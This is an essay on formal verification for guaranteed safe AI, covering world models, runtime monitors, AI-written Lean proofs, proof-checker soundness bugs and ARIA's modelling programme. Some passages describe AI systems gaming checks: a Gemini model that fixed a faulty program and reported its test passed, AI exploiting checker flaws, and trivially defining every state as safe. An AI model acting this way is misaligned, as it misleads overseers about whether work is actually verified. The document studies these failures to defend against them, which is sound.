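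Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the guaranteed safe AI approach hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because its developers still have to convince everyone else that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what might go wrong and why.

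The stuck valve example partly supports this. People think to ask whether a failed valve stays failed because they know about valves, and the proof goes through even if nobody asks. But the proof needs the words "whatever has happened before", and a reader who sees them in a hypothesis knows what to ask the manufacturer. The proof is then a useful aid to threat modelling, though not a guarantee.

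Andrew Dickson makes a more basic objection: adequate models of most AI threats don't exist. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need far better measurements of the starting conditions than anyone can make. Formal verification of the Perseverance rover's software covered bugs in the code but not the landing on Mars, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

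Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that the basic laws are known. He said the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in ordinary experience, and each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules for larger scales. Others in the discussion objected that scientists fit these larger-scale models to measurements, case by case, and that nobody has worked out from particle physics alone how water freezes under pressure. The objection seems right for most purposes. In the tank example, the laws of physics may determine how often a particular valve jams, but nobody could calculate the rate from them without knowing about every burr and grain of sand.

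Omohundro's second reply is better. Engineers can design a system that is easy to verify instead of having to verify whatever system they are given. An overflow pipe at level 10, wide enough to carry the whole inflow, would make the drain's failure rate irrelevant to whether the tank spills. The safety case would then depend on the pipe staying clear, which is much easier to check.

A similar disagreement concerns machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving their products safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that the proposal was only for a machine that provably makes nothing outside a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. That looks achievable, but safety then depends on the board's judgement, which the proof does not check. Hatfield-Dodds's objection does apply to one example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe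 AI*, which calls for a world model of how molecular structures cause disease.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann mainly replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature or requiring perfect knowledge of the starting conditions. To rule out infection by a virus, one could check whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. It wouldn't cover toxins, which can do harm without any virus entering a cell.

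In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and informative enough to prove anything worthwhile. The tank example shows how the two aims conflict. A model in which the drain may jam at any moment and stay jammed is surely cautious enough, but no one can prove from it that the tank won't overflow. A model that limits the probability of each failure to 0.01 gives a good bound on the probability of overflow, but the limit may be false. Whether a useful middle ground exists has to be settled case by case, and Hatfield-Dodds asks for a demonstration project.

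Ammann limits the approach to fields with solid science and little chaos, such as managing an electrical grid, and doubts that it suits chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating because advocates describe a narrow scope when discussing feasibility and a broad one when arguing that the approach is important.

### Watching the assumptions at run time

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. However, a guarantee relative to a model depends on conditions, and a monitor can check some of them.

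*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives monitors from models verified in KeYmaera X. The monitor compares each new measurement with the previous one and checks whether the model could have produced the change. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) explains that the verified model itself can't be used for this check because it contains differential equations and nondeterministic choices. ModelPlex therefore uses a proof to turn the model into plain arithmetic. For the hybrid tank, the monitor would check that no more than a minute has passed since the last sample and that the level has changed by (1 − d)t, where d is the drain rate and t is the time elapsed.

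ModelPlex also checks the controller's decisions, and can prevent harm by rejecting a bad command before the valve moves and switching to a safe fallback. But a departure from the modelled physics has already begun by the time a sensor shows it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that the monitor detects such departures as early as possible, but recovery is guaranteed only if the fallback takes over when the departure starts.

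For the random tank, a single drain failure is no evidence against the model, which predicts about five in 1,000 steps. Two in a row are more suspicious, since a valve with independent failures produces such a pair in only about 5% of 1,000-step runs. But if the drain sticks at level 8, the water rises to 9 and then 10 by the time the monitor has recorded two failures, so the fallback has only the next step in which to prevent an overflow.

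The backup must also not depend on the part that has failed. Ammann describes an arrangement in which an untrusted AI controller may take any action as long as a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety. The verifier then needs to check only a couple of steps ahead. If the backup can lower the water only through the same drain, the arrangement fails when the valve does, but a backup that shuts off the inflow would still work. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for self-driving cars, where monitors check that the car is still in conditions its model covers, and a backup system with weaker assumptions takes over if it is not.

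A monitor can compare the model only with sensor readings. If the tank's sensor freezes at 7, the monitor soon raises an alarm, because the model predicts a rise to 8. But if the sensor always reads 3 units too low and the tank starts at 10, the valve opens when the true level is 11, and the water alternates between 10 and 11. The readings alternate between 7 and 8, as the model predicts, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

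## How AI now finds the proofs

The proofs about the tank have been short enough to write by hand. A model of an electrical grid might need thousands of longer ones, and until recently the effort of writing them kept most engineers away from proof assistants. AI systems can now write proofs on that scale with little help, although the most striking evidence comes from mathematics.

### Automation before language models

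Proof assistants automated part of this work long before language models existed. A decision procedure is an algorithm that can determine whether any statement of a restricted kind is true. Such a procedure exists for statements about whole numbers that use only addition and comparison, and the `omega` tactic, which handled the tank's levels, implements much of one. No decision procedure exists if the statements can also multiply variables together.

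Isabelle's Sledgehammer can be run on any goal but may fail to prove it. It selects up to several hundred library theorems that look relevant, translates them and the goal into the simpler logics of outside provers, and runs several provers at once. When one succeeds, Sledgehammer keeps only the list of theorems the prover used, which is often short. A tactic inside Isabelle then rebuilds the proof from that list.

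Lean's `grind` works inside dependent type theory and needs no translation. In their 2026 talk, the Lean developers compare it to a whiteboard. It assumes that the goal is false, writes down the known facts and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the facts on the board are that tanks `s` and `t` are equal, `s` is at level 8 and `t` is at level 7 or lower. `grind` merges `s` and `t`, concludes that their levels are equal, and passes the levels to an arithmetic solver, which finds the contradiction. It can also split a problem into cases and add library theorems that match something on the board.

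These tools fill in steps but seldom supply the idea behind a proof. They don't normally attempt induction, for example, so a person had to choose the tank's invariant.

### Propose, check, try again

A language model can suggest the idea, and its mistakes do little harm because Lean rejects them. Suppose we ask a model to prove that a tank starting at 8 or lower is never at exactly 9. It might first try induction on the claim itself: if the level isn't 9 now, it won't be 9 after the next step. Lean rejects this, and the error message lists leftover conditions that a level of 10 satisfies, because water at 10 falls to 9. The claim is still true, since this tank never reaches 10, but it is too weak for the induction to work. On the next attempt the model can use the stronger invariant from before:

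```lean
theorem never_9 (s : Tank) (h8 : s.level ≤ 8) (n : Nat) :
    (run s n).level ≠ 9 := by
  have := never_above_8 s h8 n
  omega
```

Because the checker catches a model's hallucinations, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models.

The proof assistant's error messages help AI find proofs. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 gaps that people had marked with `sorry` in 78 public Lean projects. Google's Gemini Flash 3 filled 10.8% of them with one attempt each and 20.5% with 32 independent attempts. When it saw the error message after each failure, it filled 27.9% with at most 16 attempts, and a tool for searching mathlib raised this to 30.3%. All the methods together filled 35.7%. Ordinary tactics alone filled 8.4%, including some gaps that none of the language models filled.

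Those models are from late 2025, so the rates are probably out of date. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the statements may be false.

One gap, from the project on Brownian motion, concerned paths that may jump but have a limit on each side of every jump. The task was to show that squaring a path's size preserves this property. With the search tool, Gemini cited a library lemma that doesn't exist. Without the tool, it built the proof from the project's own definition. World models will consist largely of such local definitions, which mathlib doesn't cover.

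### Dividing a proof among agents

The loop fails when a problem is too large for one model to keep track of. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a project that translated a textbook from Rocq to Lean, a model never succeeded when it attempted a statement together with more than nine of its dependencies. Each dependency added to an attempt cut the success rate by about two thirds.

The remedy is to divide the proof into a graph of lemmas. The proof of the theorem `never_above_8` uses the lemma `step_le` but needs only its statement. One agent can therefore prove the theorem while another proves the lemma, and neither has to read the other's work. If the lemma is still too hard, an agent can prove it from smaller lemmas and leave those for other agents to prove.

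Anthropic used this method for Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Mathematicians had expected a Lean version to take years, but in August 2026 dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote one in 11 days. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

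The successful run used a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes it as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents consult the tree to decide what to prove next. Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files, which saves compilation time, and gives each statement an English description so that agents can find and reuse it.

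The final Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, and the agents produced about six billion tokens of output. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, though they sometimes set priorities. The agents had a published proof to follow and adapted 106 files from earlier projects.

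Because many agents work from each other's statements, a false lemma can waste a lot of effort. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma after arguing through one case. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. Even if both had missed the mistake, Lean would not have accepted a proof of the lemma, so the final theorem would still have been safe.

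Two other projects reached a similar size in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the Lean and mathlib organisations certified the proof a day later and described it as 17 million lines of Lean that depend directly only on mathlib. The mathematics was new, and Alpöge and Claude developed it in about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge does not yet understand all of the arguments. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that he released code instead of a traditional proof because a printed version would be too long for anyone to check.

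The third project formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference textbook, mainly about algebraic geometry, that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* relays a TechCrunch report that AxiomMath's agents turned about 7,654 pages of it into some 16 million lines of Lean. That is about 2,100 lines per page. The three projects total about 46 million lines, while mathlib had two million in October 2025.

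### Verified software

Software is closer to world modelling than number theory is. Every new program brings its own definitions, and no library contains theorems about them.

Verifying a program used to be extremely laborious. seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. According to Kleppmann, proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or half a working day for every line of C.

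In 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested language models on "vericoding", writing a program together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language that leaves most of the proof to an automatic solver. The tasks differed between languages, so the comparison is rough.

By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could solve 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from that benchmark, according to Yao's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). The model had up to 50 turns per task to test its work in Lean and search mathlib. When Yao ran current models with the original method and without extended reasoning, the closed American models did about as well as their predecessors, so much of the improvement probably comes from the longer loop.

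Each of the 161 problems in the CLEVER benchmark starts with an English description. An AI system has to write a formal specification, prove it equivalent to a person's reference specification, write the program, and prove it correct. The best systems in the original evaluation completed one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three newer agents on the benchmark in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. The strongest, based on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a defensible specification and a program that provably met it for 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96.2%). But only 60 of those 151 specifications were provably equivalent to the reference.

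Much of this gap came from the references. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 15 problems, somebody had written "the input is valid and the output is correct" instead of "if the input is valid, the output is correct". The "and" version is false for every invalid input, so no program can meet it. For another 13 problems, the English had more than one reasonable reading. The agents decided which readings were reasonable, although Sosso and colleagues inspected the strongest agent's work.

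Proving a program correct often failed to expose a bad specification. For 34 of the flawed reference specifications, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the specification. Comparing two separately written specifications revealed many more of the errors.

That comparison would help with world models too. Suppose two agents separately formalised the English description of the tank, and only one had the valve respond to the level before the inflow. Their models would not be equivalent, and an engineer would see from the failed proof which sentence to fix. The comparison wouldn't help if both agents made the same wrong choice.

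A specification can also be correct but incomplete. *P³* (2026) points out that agents sometimes pass vericoding benchmarks with programs whose running time grows exponentially, because the specifications don't limit running time.

AI systems have also started to write specifications for software that people already use. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that studies a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems in Lean with almost no human work. On three codebases it produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because many of the theorems could be trivial and anyone can check a bug against the code.

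The Lean developers describe a larger project in which Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the part of the Move language that controls how programs share access to data. The work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled the routine cases, but new proof strategies, such as the one for function calls, still needed human insight.

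Large programs also strain the proof assistant itself. Before anyone can prove such a program correct, a tool has to generate the statements that need proofs from its code, much as `split` produced two goals from the tank's valve rule. The Lean developers say that doing this inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far". Their new framework, the one that kept proof time linear in Erbsen's test problem, is meant to fix this. It has already made Velvet, a verifier written in Lean, faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 tests; Velvet was previously about three times slower. A better language model can't compensate for slow checking, because it has to wait for Lean after every attempt.

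### From these results to world models

An AI system can probably prove a true statement about a world model if it is given the statement and all the definitions. Results in mathematics and on short programs suggest this, although nobody has yet tested it on a world model of comparable size. No prover can prove a statement that does not follow from the model. For the tank whose drain may jam at any moment and stay jammed, an AI system would be most useful for finding a sequence of events that leads to an overflow.

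Missing libraries also look like a smaller obstacle than they did a year ago. Lean still lacks, for example, general theorems about differential equations with random noise. Textbooks contain the proofs, so formalising them resembles the work on Fermat's Last Theorem and the Stacks Project, and AI could plausibly do it in weeks. It may not need a large laboratory's budget either. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days.

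A library has to be easy to use as well as correct. Anthropic says its Fermat proof is not yet in a form that mathlib would accept. The models in lf-lean often wrote new copies of standard definitions instead of reusing existing ones, and Theorem Labs suspects this is partly why the Lean version is four times as long as the original. Duplicates cause trouble later because a theorem about one copy doesn't apply to the other until somebody proves that they match. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the community's own Fermat project, is more optimistic, saying AI-written formalisations are now robust enough to build on.

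The large proofs are the weakest evidence of whether AI can choose the right definitions. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only positive integers, addition and powers. If Claude had defined some intermediate object wrongly, it would only have wasted work, because the object doesn't appear in the final statement. The Riemann hypothesis uses the zeta function, which people had already defined in mathlib. The Stacks Project needed many definitions, but the agents could take them from its text. In contrast, a theorem that a tank never overflows depends on definitions of the tank, the drain and the valve, and a mistake in any of them changes what the theorem means.

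In an example from the Lean developers' talk, a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The proof leaves open whether the program compresses anything, because a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. The evidence that the new program does what zlib does is that it passed the existing test suite. For a world model, the only equivalent check is to compare it with measurements.

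Kleppmann expects the main difficulty in software to shift from proofs to specifications, and he considers that progress because a specification is much easier to write than a proof. I think this is less reassuring for world models, because writing one requires finding out how a real system, such as a drain, behaves, whereas a programmer can decide what a program should do.

### Moving between proof assistants

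If AI can write proofs this easily, choosing the wrong proof assistant might also matter less. The best test of this so far is lf-lean, which is based on *Logical Foundations*, a textbook that introduces programming and proof in Rocq. Theorem Labs had AI models translate all 1,276 of the textbook's statements into Lean and prove that each translation was faithful.

To check a translation, existing software imports the Lean version back into Rocq, where the model must prove that it matches the original. For types of data, matching means that functions can convert each version into the other and back without loss. This test is too weak for propositions because any two true propositions pass it, so `True` would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". The model must therefore also prove that the parts of the two statements correspond. A program generates the theorem to be proved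 from the Rocq source, so people had to review the generator once instead of 1,276 requirements.

The models translated 1,237 statements (97%) without help. Six hard statements blocked another 33. People spent about 15 hours on the six, and the models then finished the rest. The original has about 6,000 lines, the Lean version about 25,000, and the proofs that the two match about 215,000. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 person-years, assuming they wrote proofs at the pace of older verification projects.

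The project translated only the statements, but the lack of translated proofs matters less than it used to because an AI system can often find a new proof in the new language. A team that has written its world model in Rocq could probably move the definitions and safety specification to Lean and check that their meaning hasn't changed.

Work that depends on a large library is harder to translate. *Logical Foundations* relies on little besides Rocq's standard library, whereas a Lean model of the random tank uses mathlib's measures and Markov kernels. Anyone moving the model to Rocq would have to find or build counterparts there and prove that they match. Although Rocq and Lean have closely related logics, the translation still needed an extra axiom to reconcile how they treat propositions. Isabelle's logic differs more. The tank itself would be easy to move to Isabelle, but the type `World`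 has no direct counterpart there.

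## What has to be trusted when a proof is accepted

Nobody will read all 13 million lines of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who believes the theorem because of that proof relies on Lean's logic, its kernel, the software and hardware that run the kernel, and the people who stated the theorem in Lean.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the checker. It classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if the AI system does not intend to deceive anyone, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards exploiting a flaw in the checker.

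### Bugs in the trusted kernel

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, reports that a second, independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it.

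The proof was wrong because it relied on a bug in the trusted kernel, which skipped a type check on certain nested data types. According to the developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of False on July 28, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) say that nanoda didn't have this bug but had an unrelated one, and that one proof could exploit both.

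Other people found more holes that summer. With the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found one that the developers fixed in *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Exploiting it required a malicious tactic running in the same process as the trusted kernel, and such a tactic could already cheat in cruder ways. The notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe three more ways to prove False, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models.

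One of the three concerned the rule against extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Suppose one proof of "a safe level exists" uses level 3 and another uses level 4. If a program could extract the level from a proof, it would have to return the same level for both, so 3 would equal 4. The trusted kernel therefore rejects terms that extract data from proofs. But when it failed to determine whether a type was a proposition, it treated it as though it were not, and a specially built term could use this to derive False. Nanoda had the same bug.

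An attacker could also prove False by exploiting Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for Lean programs, including the trusted kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an input could push this count past its maximum, so that the runtime freed memory still in use. The resulting corruption made the proof possible. The developers first shipped these fixes in *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), which also dropped old versions of an arithmetic library whose bugs could cause incorrect results in Lean.

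All three routes needed a deliberately constructed input, so they hardly matter to someone checking their own work. When Schmalz asked the Isabelle mailing list in 2012 whether any prover gave stronger guarantees than Isabelle, Paulson replied that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had often seen unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and irrelevant theorems do so. His experience was with people, who seldom look for soundness bugs. AI systems can search for them at scale, and there are probably more to find, since Isabelle has had some too and Agda's developers had recorded 83 reports of them by January 2026. But the same searches let developers fix the bugs before anyone exploits them.

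### Several checkers instead of one

The usual remedy is to run the proof through a checker that somebody else wrote. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents such a checker, explains that more testing isn't enough because soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. Lean now comes with five checkers, two of which have correctness proofs. Even a perfect checker would leave open whether the rules of Lean's logic are consistent. If they are, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean cannot prove it.

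The Lean Kernel Arena tests proof checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, written in languages including Rust and COBOL. Nine of them accepted at least one invalid proof. Lean's official checker made no mistakes, although the tests can include only tricks that somebody has already thought of. The fastest checker took about a minute of processor time to check mathlib, compared with 34 minutes for the official one, so running a second checker can add little time.

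Two checkers protect well against accidental errors. If each misses one error in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss only one in a million. But an adversary chooses the input and can sometimes put an exploit for each checker into the same proof, as happened in the Collatz case. Fooling both checkers may then take only about as much work as fooling one plus fooling the other.

### Axioms and shortcuts

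An incomplete proof can also pass the trusted kernel without exploiting a bug. In the editor, Lean shows a blue double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if an earlier lemma still contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals the `sorry`, because Lean turns each one into an axiom. For a finished proof with no further assumptions, the command should list no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

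The random tank offers a tempting shortcut. The program `risk` computed the probability of an overflow within 1,000 steps, and one line turns its answer into a theorem:

```lean
theorem risk_bound : (risk 1000).2.1 < 504 / 1000000 := by
  decide +native
```

Here Lean compiles the calculation, runs it at full speed and adds the result as an axiom. The trusted kernel never repeats the calculation, so anyone who relies on the theorem has to trust Lean's compiler too. The independent checkers can't confirm the result because they don't have that compiler. Mathlib bans this shortcut, and `#print axioms` reveals it by listing an axiom with `_native` in its name. The weaker bound of 0.00102 needs no such axiom because the kernel checks its arithmetic, which is a good reason to prefer the certificate.

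Tactics are programs, and a malicious one can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the trusted kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by replaying the stored proofs. But building a malicious file can compromise the computer, and later checks on that machine then provide little assurance. For proofs that might be malicious, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator.

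Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool that checks a submitted proof against a separately written theorem statement. A person writes a challenge file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. An AI system or another person supplies a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the computer, and then checks the exported proof. The statement must match the challenge, including every definition it depends on, and the proof may use only approved axioms. The comparison matters because Lean lets users define their own notation. A solution file could redefine `≤` so that `level ≤ 10` meant `True`, and the theorem would look the same.

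### The code that runs

Anyone who runs a verified program also relies on the compiled code. A post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break the Lean version of zlib, which comes with a proof that decompression undoes compression. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacker, a Claude agent, wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent used fuzzing, running the program 105 million times on odd or damaged inputs.

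The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because each array has a 24-byte header. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads data into a 23-byte space and may overwrite whatever comes after it. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered this. Another small file gave the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. That fault was in the code that reads ZIP headers, about which nobody had stated any theorems.

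The proofs only partly explain why fuzzing found no bugs in the verified code. Fuzzing mainly detects crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. The theorem also treats decompression as a mathematical function, which can't run out of memory, so it doesn't rule out the running program doing so.

A controller for the tank would have similar gaps. A proof that its valve rule keeps the level below 10 doesn't cover a crash caused by a malformed sensor message. The developers could specify and verify the code that reads messages, but they should still fuzz the whole program, including the parts with proofs.

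### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to prove that a tank at a safe level stays safe, and gets this:

```lean
theorem stays_safe (s : Tank) (h : Safe s) : ∃ n, Safe (run s n) :=
  ⟨0, h⟩
```

The proof is correct, but `∃ n` means "for some n", and after zero steps the tank is still where it started. The engineer wanted `∀ n`, "for every n". No checker can catch this mistake, because both versions are meaningful and true. A useful test is to break the model on purpose. If someone changes the valve rule so that the drain never opens, the `∀ n` version becomes false, but the same proof of `stays_safe` still works, so that theorem can't depend on the drain.

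Formal code can be written as carelessly as any other code, and an accepted proof can make the mistakes harder to notice. A theorem may assume that a program finishes when the program's actual fault is that it runs forever. An AI system may also replace the program it was given with an easier one. When engineers gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked for a test, Gemini corrected the program and reported that the test had passed.

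In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well AI agents choose what to prove. An agent receives a Python program and has to write a Lean version, state theorems about it and prove them. Every file from OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6) passed Lean's type checker, though a file can pass with `sorry` in place of a proof. These two agents' theorems scored at most 0.105 out of 1 for agreement with reference theorems for the same programs, and no system scored above 0.156. Miranda and colleagues conclude that formulating theorems is at least as severe a bottleneck as proving them.

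Those scores probably understate how well the agents did. A language model judged the agreement, and in a separate test such judgments correlated only moderately with human ratings. An agent can also state a sound theorem that differs from the reference, as often happened on CLEVER. The models are also several months old. Still, an agent can use Lean's error messages to repair a proof but gets no comparable feedback when it has chosen the wrong theorem.

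### A comparator for a world model

Mathlib already contained a reference statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic reports that the comparator tool confirmed that Claude had proved that same statement. The *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* from lean-eval, which also uses comparator, looks for problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of new ones. No library contains an agreed definition of a particular tank, let alone an electrical grid, that could serve as a reference in the same way.

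Comparator accepts challenges that leave some definitions open, but it checks only that each of these definitions has the right name and type, passes the checker and uses approved axioms. If a challenge left `Safe` open, an AI system could define every tank as safe and prove the theorem immediately. According to Reservoir, such solutions therefore always need another verifier, possibly a person.

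For a world model, the best substitute is probably a challenge file that people write or approve line by line. It would contain the states, actions and rules, the safety specification and the main theorem. Comparator could then guarantee that no AI system changed these while looking for a proof. Some Lean users already write their main statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are accidental and not chosen to make the proof easy.

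Somebody still has to judge whether the file is right. Comparing it with a second team's version would help, as it did with the CLEVER specifications.

### How much a person has to read

The case for optimism is that checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, readers need to check only its one-line statement. If the same held for world models, people could supervise AI systems that write proofs far too long for anyone to follow.

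In the tank example, by contrast, the model and safety specification take 16 lines and the statement of `never_above_8` takes two, while the proof and its lemma take only ten. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that proofs about software also depend on many project-specific definitions, whereas most benchmarks for AI provers come from mathematics.

A large model can be short to read if its parts are alike. A network of a thousand identical tanks needs only one definition of a tank and a description of the connections. A hospital is harder to describe briefly because its patients, drugs, staff and machines each have their own rules. Readers also need to know the conventions of the library the model is built on, such as the value of 1/0.

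Suppose each definition independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake that its reader overlooks. With 20 definitions, the chance that at least one such mistake remains is about 2%. With 5,000, it is over 99%. A proof with 5,000 lemmas doesn't have this problem, because the trusted kernel checks every lemma in the same way.

A more hopeful approach is to put less into the statement. The following theorem doesn't mention valves, sensors or drains at all:

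```lean
theorem coarse_tank (level : ℕ → ℝ) (start : level 0 ≤ 9)
    (rise : ∀ n, level (n + 1) ≤ level n + 1)
    (drain : ∀ n, 8 ≤ level n → level (n + 1) ≤ level n) :
    ∀ n, level n ≤ 9 := by
  intro n
  induction n with
  | zero => exact start
  | succ n ih =>
    by_cases h : 8 ≤ level n
    · linarith [drain n h]
    · linarith [rise n, not_le.mp h]
```

A reader has to understand three hypotheses: the level starts at 9 or lower, never rises by more than 1 in a step, and doesn't rise in a step that begins at 8 or higher. The theorem covers every design that meets these conditions, however complicated it is inside.

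But `drain` now combines the sensor, the valve and the pipe in a single assumption, and one jam at level 8 makes it false. Engineers could justify the assumption without a detailed model by testing the whole assembly. If they derive it from a detailed model instead, somebody has to read that model.

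## A purpose-built modelling language instead of a proof assistant

An engineer modelling a hospital might use a queue for the patients, differential equations for the drugs and a state machine for the alarms. No proof assistant has a standard way to combine the three. The British research agency ARIA is funding a language that would combine them. Its *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme to build a common language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates.

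### What the language must cover

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann notes that real systems mix discrete control, continuous motion, chance and neural networks. Good languages exist for each, but adopting any one of them would limit what the programme could model. Ammann therefore wants a foundation on which people can define and combine such languages.

The state space can be infinite. The only restriction is that it be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. The real line qualifies, because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover it, so a state can be a single number such as the level of a tank. A state can also be something that no finite list of numbers describes, such as the curve giving the temperature at every height in the tank, because the space of temperature curves with bounded slopes is σ-compact too.

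Changes of state may be deterministic, random or nondeterministic. The language has to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. A specification might limit the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing, so the language must also express counterfactuals.

### The bet on categories

Engineers already simulate complex machines in languages such as Modelica. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, wrote in ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) that these languages can't adequately express probabilistic models or track their versions, let alone hold proofs about neural controllers. The report's example of success is the relational database, which began in 1970 when Edgar Codd described stored data as tables with a small algebra of operations on them. SQL and most modern databases grew out of his work.

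Category theory is the programme's candidate for the algebra. It studies objects, arrows between them, and how arrows combine. Ammann points out that circuits, syntax trees and Petri nets are all diagrams in this sense, so one foundation could support them all. Baez (2025) suggests in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that software based on abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. He is a mathematician whose work the programme uses, but he chose not to join it. Ammann calls the choice of category theory a bet, which is fair because neither Ammann nor Baez compares it with other foundations.

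### Two tanks in series

The programme uses the double operadic theory of systems to describe how systems combine. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, leave the definition of a system open because different fields need different definitions, but every system has an interface, the part that its surroundings can affect or observe. A composition pattern connects interfaces, and applying it to some systems produces a larger system with its own interface.

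Take the original tank, but let its inflow come from outside. Its interface consists of the inflow it receives and the outflow it releases. Placing two tanks in series sends the first one's outflow into the second. For systems that move in steps, Lean can express this directly:

```lean
structure Machine (In Out : Type) where
  State : Type
  next  : State → In → State
  out   : State → Out

def series {A B C : Type} (f : Machine A B) (g : Machine B C) :
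    Machine A C where
  State := f.State × g.State
  next  := fun s a => (f.next s.1 a, g.next s.2 (f.out s.1))
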